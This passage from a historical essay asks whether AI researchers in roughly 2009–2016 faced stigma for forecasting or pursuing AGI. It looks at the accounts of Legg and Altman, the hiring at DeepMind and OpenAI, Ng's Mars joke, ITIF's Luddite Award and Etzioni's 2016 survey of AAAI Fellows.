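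### How people reacted at the time

In the comments under the 2009 post, before events had made Legg look good, Carl Shulman was unconvinced by Legg's 90% credibility region, which ran from 2018 to 2036. He said that he needed a good explanation of why others with comparable knowledge reached different conclusions, and mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He said that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave dates similar to his, but acknowledged that this was quite likely a selection bias.

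Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, passed the forecast on with less scrutiny as "today's AI prediction", a mild joke about how many such predictions there were. That Halloween, Legg had told about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London that almost-human-level programs might be running on the most powerful supercomputers by the early 2020s, before anyone had a practical theory of how to make them safe. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, thought it reckless to assume that AGI would take longer. A commenter replied that nobody had yet built anything as complex as a mouse, so expecting superhuman AI in ten years was a bit of a stretch.

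These are ordinary arguments, but they came from people who chose to read about AGI or spend Halloween afternoon at a talk on it. The best evidence about everyone else is Legg's reply, lower down in the comments, to a reader who had been put off by the quarrels on an AGI mailing list. Legg told him not to judge the field by the list. Most of the AGI researchers he knew, he wrote, had almost no internet presence and didn't mention AGI in their papers either, "for fear of being labelled a crank in academic circles where they work".

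He wrote this before DeepMind existed and while explaining something else, so he had less reason to dramatise than a successful founder looking back. His account also describes self-censorship directly. But it is second-hand, names nobody, and describes a penalty that people feared without saying whether anyone had suffered it. These researchers also kept quiet about AGI in general, and some of them may have thought it was a century away.

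If he was right about them, outsiders would have misread the field. In an online discussion of Legg's post, one reader asked why nearly all mainstream scientists seemed oblivious if AGI really might be only 15 years away. He put about 5% on the possibility that they had missed something so striking. His inference relied on scientists saying what they think, so it is much weaker if those who took AGI seriously were leaving it out of their papers.

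Unlike the people he described, Legg published his predicted dates for human-level AI under his own name. He also gave a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit, the neuroscience institute at University College London (UCL) where he worked. Some of the neuroscientists there suggested he write a review paper with them on what AGI designers could learn from the brain.

### What the founders remember

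Later accounts describe a more hostile climate. When Hannah Fry introduced Legg on the December 2025 podcast, she said that he had been talking about AGI when people considered it, "in his words, the lunatic fringe". She was quoting an earlier remark, which describes a general attitude and no particular incident. The same is true of his recollection that Hinton and Bengio had thought him "pretty crazy". In the 2009 comments, Legg recommended their papers on deep belief networks to readers who wanted to learn about AGI. So two of the people who knew most about the methods he was counting on thought his date was absurd. That looks more like a disagreement between experts than a taboo, though it could have been both.

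The founders are probably right that AGI was a fringe idea. Will Douglas Heaven, who has no stake in making its early believers look brave, agrees that it began as one. His article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025) argues that belief in AGI still resembles a conspiracy theory. This agreement about AGI's early status doesn't show whether the idea deserved to be on the fringe.

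The best-known anecdote is about Hassabis's talk at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. According to a magazine profile that SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, reprinted, he said that he would be talking about different approaches to building... and then stalled before he said "AGI". The writer thought it was "as though" he had just realised that he was stating his ambition out loud. But the writer also described him as trying to control his nerves, and nervous speakers stall over all sorts of words. The summit was also probably one of the easiest places in the world to say "AGI", so if he did hesitate because of the taboo, he had probably picked it up elsewhere.

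### Posts, grants and investors

None of this testimony includes an example of a job, grant or paper refused because of a forecast, and Legg's own record up to 2014 doesn't suggest such a refusal. After his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, received a postdoctoral grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation and joined the Gatsby Unit, according to a notice for the Halloween talk (estropico, 2009). According to the notice, he had also published in leading journals.

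The prize is weak evidence against a stigma, since an organisation with "Singularity" in its name was likely to sympathise with his views. The Swiss grant and the post at UCL are stronger evidence, because mainstream scientists made those decisions. They may have judged his mathematics and ignored his forecasts. Still, loudly and publicly forecasting near-term human-level AI evidently didn't stop him from getting a good job as a young researcher.

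In August 2009, in a post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg proposed that the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, act as "a kind of AGI VC company". It would back several promising teams, drop those that stalled, and concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress. A year later, he and Hassabis needed a backer themselves. They went to the Singularity Summit, where Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, according to one review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. Another review, the Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026), mentions an early investor who called DeepMind's aim "finding God's algorithm".

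The taboo seems to have helped DeepMind raise money from Thiel. A third book review says that he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found "too mainstream in 2012" bizarre. Thiel may have had an odd idea of the mainstream, or he may have wanted a better-sounding reason than the price. A view that damages a professor's reputation can attract an investor who makes money when the consensus is wrong.

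Funding later became tight, and Hassabis, who disliked spending time raising money, agreed to sell DeepMind to Google in 2014. The sale shows that DeepMind's stated goal of building AGI didn't put off one of the world's largest technology companies. It is weaker evidence that Google believed AGI would arrive by any particular date, because Google was also buying an exceptional group of researchers.

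Hassabis and Legg succeeded, so they are a skewed sample. Anyone who lost a post over the same views would be worth finding, but the record so far includes only the unnamed researchers in Legg's comment, who feared a penalty.

### Hiring through the taboo

Legg told Patel that it was always hard to hire people to work on AGI safety. In about 2013 DeepMind made its first such hire, who agreed to work on it only part-time because he worried that dropping his other research would hurt his career. He had already published on the subject, so he was afraid of having nothing else to show, rather than of being associated with it at all. Legg was his employer and was recalling this ten years later, but the account describes a career decision that one person made because of a penalty he expected.

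Legg also made use of the taboo in job interviews, where he brought up how soon AGI might arrive. Because the subject was disreputable in those years, a calm answer helped him identify people who could think about things well beyond the state of the art. The conversations could unsettle even those who joined. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that hers had made her worry about her children's future.

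Legg did not say that applicants had to share his predicted date for AGI, so one who calmly argued for 2060 should have passed. TIME did not report whether anyone lost an offer for laughing. The screening did not fill the company with enthusiasts. By 2023, the AGI community that Legg had started inside DeepMind had about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the staff.

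## OpenAI's declared goal of AGI, 2014–2020

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and runs it, has said that talk of AGI endangered careers. In a Bloomberg interview published in January 2025, he said it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder*, quoted him calling the subject "cancelable" and described the possible consequences as career-ruining.

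Legg remembered that people thought he was crazy. Altman went further, describing people who avoided a conversation for fear of being associated with the speaker, which is a response to stigma. But he named nobody who kept away or whose career suffered. He also didn't mention having given a date for AGI, so the fear he described was of the goal itself.

The same interview suggests that the fear had limits, since many people were willing to discuss the project with Altman and suggest partners. They kept recommending Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Altman cornered him in a hallway at a conference, and the two arranged a dinner.

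### Fear, ridicule and indifference

Altman gave a different account in his blog post *Reflections*, published within hours of the Bloomberg interview. Altman (2025) wrote that very few people had cared about OpenAI at the start, and that those who did mostly thought it had "no chance of success". Indifference and doubt are milder reactions than fear, and a researcher who thinks a project will fail may turn down a job there without worrying about what colleagues would say.

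In March 2023, Sam Altman called OpenAI a "badly mocked org" in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). According to Altman, an eminent AI scientist at a large industrial laboratory privately messaged reporters to say that OpenAI's people weren't very good, that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI, and that the reporters shouldn't be giving the company their time.

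This is the most specific allegation in Altman's testimony. If it is accurate, a powerful figure tried to reduce OpenAI's press coverage, partly because of its goal. Reporters would have the messages, so the allegation could be checked, but Altman named neither the scientist nor the reporters. The scientist also called the team weak, a separate criticism that he might have made of any new laboratory with a billion dollars in pledges.

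Altman's other favourite example has little to do with AGI's reputation. In June 2025, he told an audience of founders, in a talk also transcribed by The Singju Post, that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had once written that OpenAI had a 0% chance of success. In the e-mail, which OpenAI has since published, Musk gave OpenAI no chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. He doubted OpenAI's prospects, but he was already convinced that advanced AI was coming and dangerous.

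### The launch

In 2014 Altman had less to lose than an academic. That February, Graham (2014) announced in *Sam Altman for President* that Altman would take over Y Combinator, the best-known investor in very young technology companies. A year later Altman published two blog posts, reproduced in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, the first on why people should be afraid of machine intelligence and the second on what they should do about it. He kept his job until 2019, when he chose to leave to run OpenAI full time. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* suggested that he had given up "one of the most coveted seats in Silicon Valley" to pursue OpenAI.

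Altman also said in the June 2025 talk that OpenAI nearly didn't start because AGI had seemed like a pipe dream, Y Combinator offered plenty of other good work, and DeepMind looked "impossibly far ahead". DeepMind already had the same goal and Google's money behind it. Altman repeated the point about DeepMind under oath in May 2026, according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

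Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to press stories that kept quoting the same few sceptics. It listed prominent AI researchers who had raised concerns about superintelligence, including full professors with many highly cited papers. Alexander selected the names, so the list can't show how common the view was, but it does show that any taboo on the subject didn't silence everyone.

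OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 was more cautious than Altman later recalled. He told Fridman that "we said we were going to work on AGI", but Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the announcement, wrote of "human-level AI" and said it was hard to predict when it might come within reach. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, used similar words in *My path to OpenAI*, where he describes "moving humanity to safe human-level AI" as the one problem he could imagine happily working on for the rest of his life.

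The announcement named Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel among OpenAI's advisers. By Legg's account, Bengio had thought Legg's prediction of 2028 pretty crazy, yet he was willing to be publicly associated with a laboratory aiming at human-level AI. He could do both because the announcement gave no date for reaching that goal. Much of the press coverage focused on the money and on Musk's fear of AI. Alexander took the goal seriously, and his "Should AI Be Open?", published a week after the launch, was one of the sharpest early criticisms. He argued that if superhuman AI was possible, giving everybody access to it might be a terrible idea.

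The hiring record fits Altman's account a little better. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* in April 2016 that Bengio had drawn up a list of leading researchers for Brockman. Many of them liked the idea but were wary of leaving their jobs. Stigma might explain some of that hesitation, but so would the fact that the laboratory didn't exist yet. Their employers also fought to keep them. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, told Metz that he had received "borderline crazy" offers worth two or three times what he thought he could normally get.

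Sutskever confirmed in court that he had turned down $6 million to join OpenAI, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He gave up a great deal of money, but he was still well paid to work on AGI: OpenAI's tax filings show that he received about $1.9 million in 2016. The one broken relationship on record was over the loss of an employee rather than over AGI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* reports Musk's testimony that Google co-founder Larry Page, angry that Musk had hired Sutskever, never spoke to him again.

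### Laughter and a billion dollars

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is close to Nilsson's employment test and requires much more than the ability to hold a conversation. OpenAI also said in the charter that the timeline to AGI was uncertain.

At an event for investors in San Francisco in May 2019, somebody asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He answered that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn a return. The audience laughed. Altman told them that it was all right to laugh, but that he actually believed this would happen.

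The audience had a fair reason to laugh, since Altman had just proposed asking a machine that didn't yet exist for a business plan. They might have laughed just as much if he had said the machine would arrive in 2070, so the laughter may not have been about his timeline. Any ridicule he faced didn't stop him from raising money. Two months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, one of the largest sums any AI laboratory had received, and the two companies said openly that the purpose was to build AGI.

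Some outsiders were still mocking the goal of AGI in January 2021. Mind Matters' *#2 Computers Can Be As Smart As Humans If We Crowdfund Them!* (2021) ridiculed Altman's "leap of faith", and in it Eric Holloway said that Altman was taking "a crazy movement to its logical conclusion". The site belongs to the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design and whose writers generally deny that a computer could think at all. AI researchers were unlikely to be troubled by the article.

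### Publicity and secrecy

Much of what AI researchers called hype during these years was about how OpenAI announced its work. On 14 February 2019 it presented GPT-2, a program that had learned from about eight million web pages to continue any text it was given. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns). It worried that people would use the program to mass-produce spam and fake news, and described its decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure. The *Guardian* reported that the program might be "too dangerous to release".

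Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its result, spreading fear and making the work impossible to reproduce. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that new human beings could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a blog post called "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". He was puzzled that OpenAI seemed to think its technology differed from what everyone else in the field was building.

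Even someone who expected AGI by 2030 could have made all of these complaints, and critics would have made the first two about other laboratories that behaved the same way. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could take this as proof that the alarm had been excessive. OpenAI could reply that unnecessary caution does little harm, and that the field needed practice before a more dangerous model came along.

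A second dispute, over accuracy, began in October 2019, when OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Gary Marcus objected that the publicity could mislead people, because a conventional algorithm had worked out the moves and the neural network had only learned to carry them out. OpenAI had disclosed that the hand succeeded 60% of the time on an average scramble and 20% on the hardest. Altman gave a roughly similar assessment to Marcus's in June 2025, saying the hand "could sort of barely do a Rubik's Cube".

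The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI in 2019 and wrote about the visit in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. She reported that critics had repeatedly accused the laboratory of feeding hype about AI and sometimes of mischaracterising its results, and that many researchers therefore kept their distance. Britt Paris, who studied disinformation at Rutgers University, told her that OpenAI had seemed to be trying to capitalise on panic about AI.

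Hao reported at the time that OpenAI was kept at arm's length. This was a real penalty, so her account is better evidence than Altman's recollection that OpenAI suffered socially. But she attributed the treatment to the laboratory's publicity, and most of the hostility would have remained if the forecast for AGI had been 2090 instead of 2030.

### Scale and new ideas

Other critics thought OpenAI was doing expensive engineering with existing methods. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network inside GPT-2, in 2017. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, used nearly the same design as GPT-2 but had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. Academic researchers earn recognition mostly for new methods, so many of them saw a larger version of an old one as a demonstration of OpenAI's budget.

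Altman thinks this taste misled the field. In an interview published by Scale AI, he said that OpenAI did "more of what works" and that he found it weird that most research labs did less of it. In a September 2025 post about two colleagues, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, he recalled that they scaled up reinforcement learning when the conventional wisdom was that it didn't scale. The resulting system beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

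Hutter had complained in 2009 that the leading conferences preferred work that extended established techniques, which is nearly the opposite of Altman's complaint. Both men may have been describing reviewers who were unconvinced by the work they wanted to do. In any case, NeurIPS, the field's main conference, gave the GPT-3 paper one of its best-paper awards in December 2020.

Critics of GPT-3 also made arguments that bore directly on timelines. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published examples in which it continued simple stories absurdly, and concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. LeCun compared trying to build intelligent machines by enlarging language models to trying to reach the moon by building aeroplanes that fly higher. The aeroplanes might break altitude records, he wrote, but reaching the moon would need a completely different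 approach. He was arguing on the merits, accepting that the models were improving but denying that the improvement led to human-level intelligence.

Altman partly agreed with the critics. He wrote on Twitter in July 2020 that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much", because the system still had serious weaknesses and made very silly mistakes.

### "No such thing as AGI"

Senior researchers also attacked the goal itself. In May 2020 Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that Musk had no idea what he was talking about when he talked about AI. "There is no such thing as AGI," he added, "and we are nowhere near matching human intelligence". He said he believed many people in the AI community would be happy to say so publicly.

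Pesenti had given his reasons to *Wired* a few months earlier. He said Facebook's laboratory also wanted to match human intelligence and was still very far from doing so. But he and many of his colleagues, including LeCun, disliked the term AGI. He thought it disingenuous to call human intelligence "general" when it isn't very general, and he said other people used AGI to mean something much more extravagant, such as machines that improve themselves without limit.

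His position was therefore milder than his tweet. He shared OpenAI's ambition but rejected its vocabulary and thought the goal was distant. In the tweet he left out his argument and appealed to what the community thought. That could have harmed people other than Musk, who was in no danger because his companies were not looking for Facebook's approval. A junior researcher at Facebook who expected AGI by 2035, for example, would have learned that her boss regarded such people as ignorant, though nobody has reported that this happened.

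Hao wrote in her 2020 article that the field was still debating whether human-like autonomous systems were possible, while half of OpenAI's staff bet that AGI was likely within 15 years. Such a wide disagreement could explain some of the hostility even if there was no taboo. Someone who thinks a goal is impossible will naturally see publicity about it as hype and money spent on it as waste. Some doubters may also have meant, like Pesenti, that the concept was confused.

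### The other 1%

Altman believes the same ridicule helped OpenAI hire. In the June 2025 talk he said that 99% of the world had thought the founders were crazy when they announced that they were going for AGI. He said the idea resonated with the other 1%, which included a lot of smart people, and "there wasn't really anywhere else for them to go". He added that a startup doing the same thing as everyone else finds it very hard to concentrate talent.

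The argument works because a small laboratory needs to attract only a few people. Suppose 4,000 people could do the work and 1% of them badly want to build AGI. A company with an ordinary goal competes with every other employer for all 4,000. A company trying to build AGI has only 40 real prospects, but few rivals can offer them what they want, so it can hire them for a smaller salary, as OpenAI did with Sutskever. A pool of 40 could have been enough for OpenAI, which by Altman's account began with eight people and then had 20.

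This depends on the 40 being at least as good as everyone else. If enthusiasm for AGI had been most common among weak researchers, the filter would have selected for them. It also depends on there being no other employer of the same kind, but Altman said in the same talk that DeepMind had seemed impossibly far ahead, and people who wanted to work on AGI in 2015 could join it in London. OpenAI differed in being a San Francisco nonprofit that promised to publish its research, and that promise may have contributed as much to its advantage as the taboo did.

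Still, the claim is plausible, and it implies that a goal stigmatized in one community can attract people in another. The goal that embarrassed a professor applying for a grant could impress a young engineer who wanted to do something his teachers thought impossible, and whose future colleagues admired him for ignoring the stigma. As with Legg's hiring at DeepMind, the later agreement of people chosen this way is weak evidence that they are right.

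### The uses of having been doubted

Altman has a commercial interest in how this history is told. In May 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and preparing to go public, Observer reported, and much of that value rests on what investors expect its future systems to do. Hearing that experts laughed and were wrong encourages investors to discount experts who are sceptical now.

At the end of *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence. He admitted that this sounded "somewhat crazy to even talk about", but added that OpenAI had been there before and was fine with being there again. In a later post, *Ten years*, he thanked customers for their "unreasonably high-conviction bet on us". Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, reports that he forecast AGI would arrive during Donald Trump's term, in the same interview where he described it as once cancelable, and notes that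 he also admitted to moving the goalposts. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him from that interview calling AGI "a very sloppy term".

Past ridicule is weak evidence for a new forecast, and not all the early doubters were wrong. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had tried and failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit, so doubters who thought in 2015 that the laboratory as announced could never build AGI had a good case. Musk's 0% estimate assumed no dramatic change, and within the following year OpenAI created a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

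The founders' memories have also become part of a legal fight. Musk testified that he thought of the idea and the name and "recruited the key people", which competes with Altman's story of pursuing Sutskever. In the same trial, Sutskever said he had compiled evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the verdict doesn't establish how the AI field treated OpenAI's founders in 2014.

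### Researchers who founded nothing

People without a company to promote would be more reliable sources, but there is much less evidence from them. Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta and a leading figure in reinforcement learning, is one counterexample to Altman's claim. At a conference in January 2015, he put a 25% chance on human-level AI by 2030 and 50% by 2040. He stated these short timelines openly before OpenAI existed, and he later won the Turing Award. But he had been a senior professor for years, so he could risk being thought eccentric.

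Students at some universities could also study AGI openly. In early 2018 MIT offered a short course called Artificial General Intelligence, with Sutskever among the guest speakers. Fridman, who organised the course, praised OpenAI and DeepMind five years later for being brave enough to talk about AGI despite mockery.

The most useful academic testimony is about what AI systems could already do, not when they would reach human level. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, then a professor at New York University, argued that researchers in natural language processing often played down the field's successes, partly in reaction to hype. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment that fooled question-answering systems by adding a distracting sentence to a passage. Later papers kept citing it as evidence of a limit of current technology, although newer systems handled such passages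 much better.

Bowman thought his colleagues meant well. They had reason to understate progress even without threats, because among people who worried about hype, overstating a system's failures carried little risk, while overstating its successes could be embarrassing. This incentive resembles the climate scientists' fear of drama. It could have lengthened AGI timelines even if the researchers never thought about AGI, because anyone extrapolating from their papers would have started from too low a point.

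## The 2016 dispute over "alarmists"

Altman and Legg recalled people mocking the goal of AGI. In a dispute that ran from late 2014 to the end of 2016, critics mocked people in print for warning about AI's dangers. These critics often conflated the view that advanced AI could do terrible harm with the view that it was coming soon.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He used the word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and argued that such a machine might pursue its goals in ways catastrophic for people. He wrote that his argument didn't depend on AI being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

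More famous people soon gave warnings too. In October 2014 Elon Musk compared work on AI to "summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Musk did think the danger was near. In a November comment that soon disappeared from the Edge website, he wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most.

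In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of research on AI's risks wrote that they expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted the research to start early because they thought it would take several decades, as managing climate change does.

Andrew Ng, who had sat on AAAI's 2008–09 panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might be crowded in hundreds of years, but working on the problem now wasn't productive. He also said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands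 of years away, though he didn't know.

When the interviewer asked whether 40 more years of faster computers would produce sentient AI, Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He said translation programs had been trained on nearly all the matching English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

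The joke spread more widely than the argument. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, reports that Ng moved the overcrowding to Alpha Centauri at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, in December 2015. Its writer remembered the original joke as being about worrying over "general AI", but in Ng's own written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, the target was worry about "evil superintelligence". If listeners commonly made the same substitution, they would have heard a joke about fear as a joke about expecting AGI at all.

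Still, Ng was speaking at a symposium that had a panel on timelines to general AI, and Legg was one of the other speakers. Ng told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that he didn't mind others setting up committees on the risks, as long as he didn't have to join one, Fortune (2016) reported. He also worried that AI would take people's jobs, and in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) he complained that hype about evil AI was covering up that problem.

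### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that favours faster technological progress. Each year it gave a mock prize named after the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. In December 2015 it published ten nominees and invited the public to vote online (ITIF 2015). The nominees included campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, states that had banned red-light cameras, and "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse".

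The alarmists won the 2015 Luddite Award with 27% of the vote. ITIF (2016) announced the result on 19 January and described them as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had stirred up fear and hysteria. The announcement named only Musk and Hawking, but The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) had also listed Bill Gates among the nominees. Neel V. Patel's *Tech think tank gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking annual Luddite Award* counted Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as a winner too. Newspapers presented the group prize as a personal one, as in the headline of Bolton (2016), *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*.

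ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, objected that raising doomsday scenarios from science fiction "spooks policymakers and the public" and would probably erode support for research. McDermott had also feared for the field's funding in 1984, but he was worried about exaggerated hopes for AI rather than exaggerated fears.

Atkinson conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that few people invested as much in AI research as Musk did. Musk had helped launch OpenAI ten days before the nominations. The announcement did not cite any date that the winners had predicted wrongly, though Atkinson called the apocalypse they feared "looming".

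Musk and Hawking don't seem to have replied publicly, and no one has reported that the award harmed them. Other people objected on their behalf. A writer at Gizmodo Australia was "a bit perturbed" to see AI alarmists listed as neo-Luddites, and traced the nomination to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had organised earlier in 2015. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* had already called that letter remarkably even-handed and blamed journalists for making it sound like a prophecy of doom. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published on a blog of the main professional society for computing, called the whole prize dumb.

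In June ITIF followed the award with a report on five "myths" about AI. WRAL TechWire's *Will AI really kill us* (2016) listed them as the claims that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity. ITIF called people who worried about privacy "AI dystopians". Those people needed no opinion about AGI, so the label here had nothing to do with timelines.

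### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. He thought news coverage of superintelligence was misleading and decided to ask AI researchers for their views. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for significant and sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that the survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, with his name and a mention of his book, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

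Eighty Fellows replied, or 41%. The shares below are the published ones, and the head counts follow from them.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he combined the last two groups. On that reading, 92.5% of the Fellows saw nothing to worry about. He also quoted an unnamed Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

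The poll is useful evidence about stigma, though Etzioni didn't design it for that. The Fellows were senior and answered anonymously, so they had little reason to misstate their views. Only six expected superintelligence by 2041. If many eminent researchers had been hiding short timelines, more Fellows should have given an answer that early.

The survey has limits. More than half of those invited didn't answer, and because it covered only Fellows, it missed anyone who had left AI or been discouraged from entering it. It also asked about superintelligence, which is a much higher bar than AGI, so a Fellow who expected AGI in 2035 and superintelligence ten years later would have ticked "more than 25 years". Some respondents may have reacted to Bostrom's name as well as to his definition.

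### What the poll did not ask

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers on that question, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. That result also rests on few people, since only 29 of the 100 replied.

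They then argued that the two surveys agreed about dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought even a 50% chance of human-level AI was more than 25 years away, so most people should be expected to think the same of superintelligence. The results were similar in their fuller analysis, according to a note from the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom founded the institute and Dafoe was an associate of it, so it wasn't neutral, but the comparison is easy to follow.

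Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom thought the typical dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to the possibility of late arrival. Etzioni's reading therefore counted both men as unworried, though they were two of the people best known for worrying about AI.

It is a mistake to dismiss concern about superintelligence because it is far off. Dafoe and Russell compared this to ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change because they are more than 25 years away. A single answer also doesn't show how uncertain the person is. Suppose a Fellow gives superintelligence a 10% chance by 2041 and a 50% chance by 2080. She will tick "more than 25 years", but she may still be very worried about a 10% chance of something she considers dangerous within 25 years.

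Someone can accept all this and still side with Ng, who doubted that anyone could do useful work on the problem so early. Dafoe and Russell answered that point less directly, by recalling that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about how far off a technology is, but not how often that happens, and people rarely retell the cases in which the expert was right.

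Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for printing the comparison with Trump and said that he had also apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. This part of his original complaint was fair, because readers of those headlines could easily have believed that superintelligence was imminent, and his poll showed that very few Fellows believed this. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

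In 2016, critics mostly called people "alarmists" for expressing concern about harm, not for predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon. Bostrom leaned toward later dates than the experts he surveyed, but critics mocked him anyway. Musk did give an early date, but ITIF objected to his comparison of AI to summoning a demon.

The "alarmist" label could still have affected forecasts indirectly. Ng and Etzioni both used long timelines as the reason not to worry, so a researcher who publicly gave an early date would have undermined that reassurance and might have expected to be called an alarmist, whatever she thought about the danger. This is an inference from their arguments. Neither Russell nor Bostrom, the two people whose dates are best documented here, changed a forecast because of the label.

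### Advice to governments

Two official reports gave the same reassurance that autumn. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was the first report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a series that Eric Horvitz and his wife endowed and modelled on the AAAI panel he had convened in 2008–09. A panel of 17, including Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, wrote the report. They were asked to study everyday life in a typical North American city, and they gave no date for AGI.

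The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and contrasted this with the more fantastic predictions in the popular press. This finding didn't address Bostrom's argument, since he hadn't claimed that the threat was imminent. The panel went further in its overview, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible", but gave no argument there for why it was probably impossible. It also warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow AI or drive it underground, and so impede work on making it safe. GeekWire contrasted the finding of no imminent threat with the worries of Hawking and Musk.

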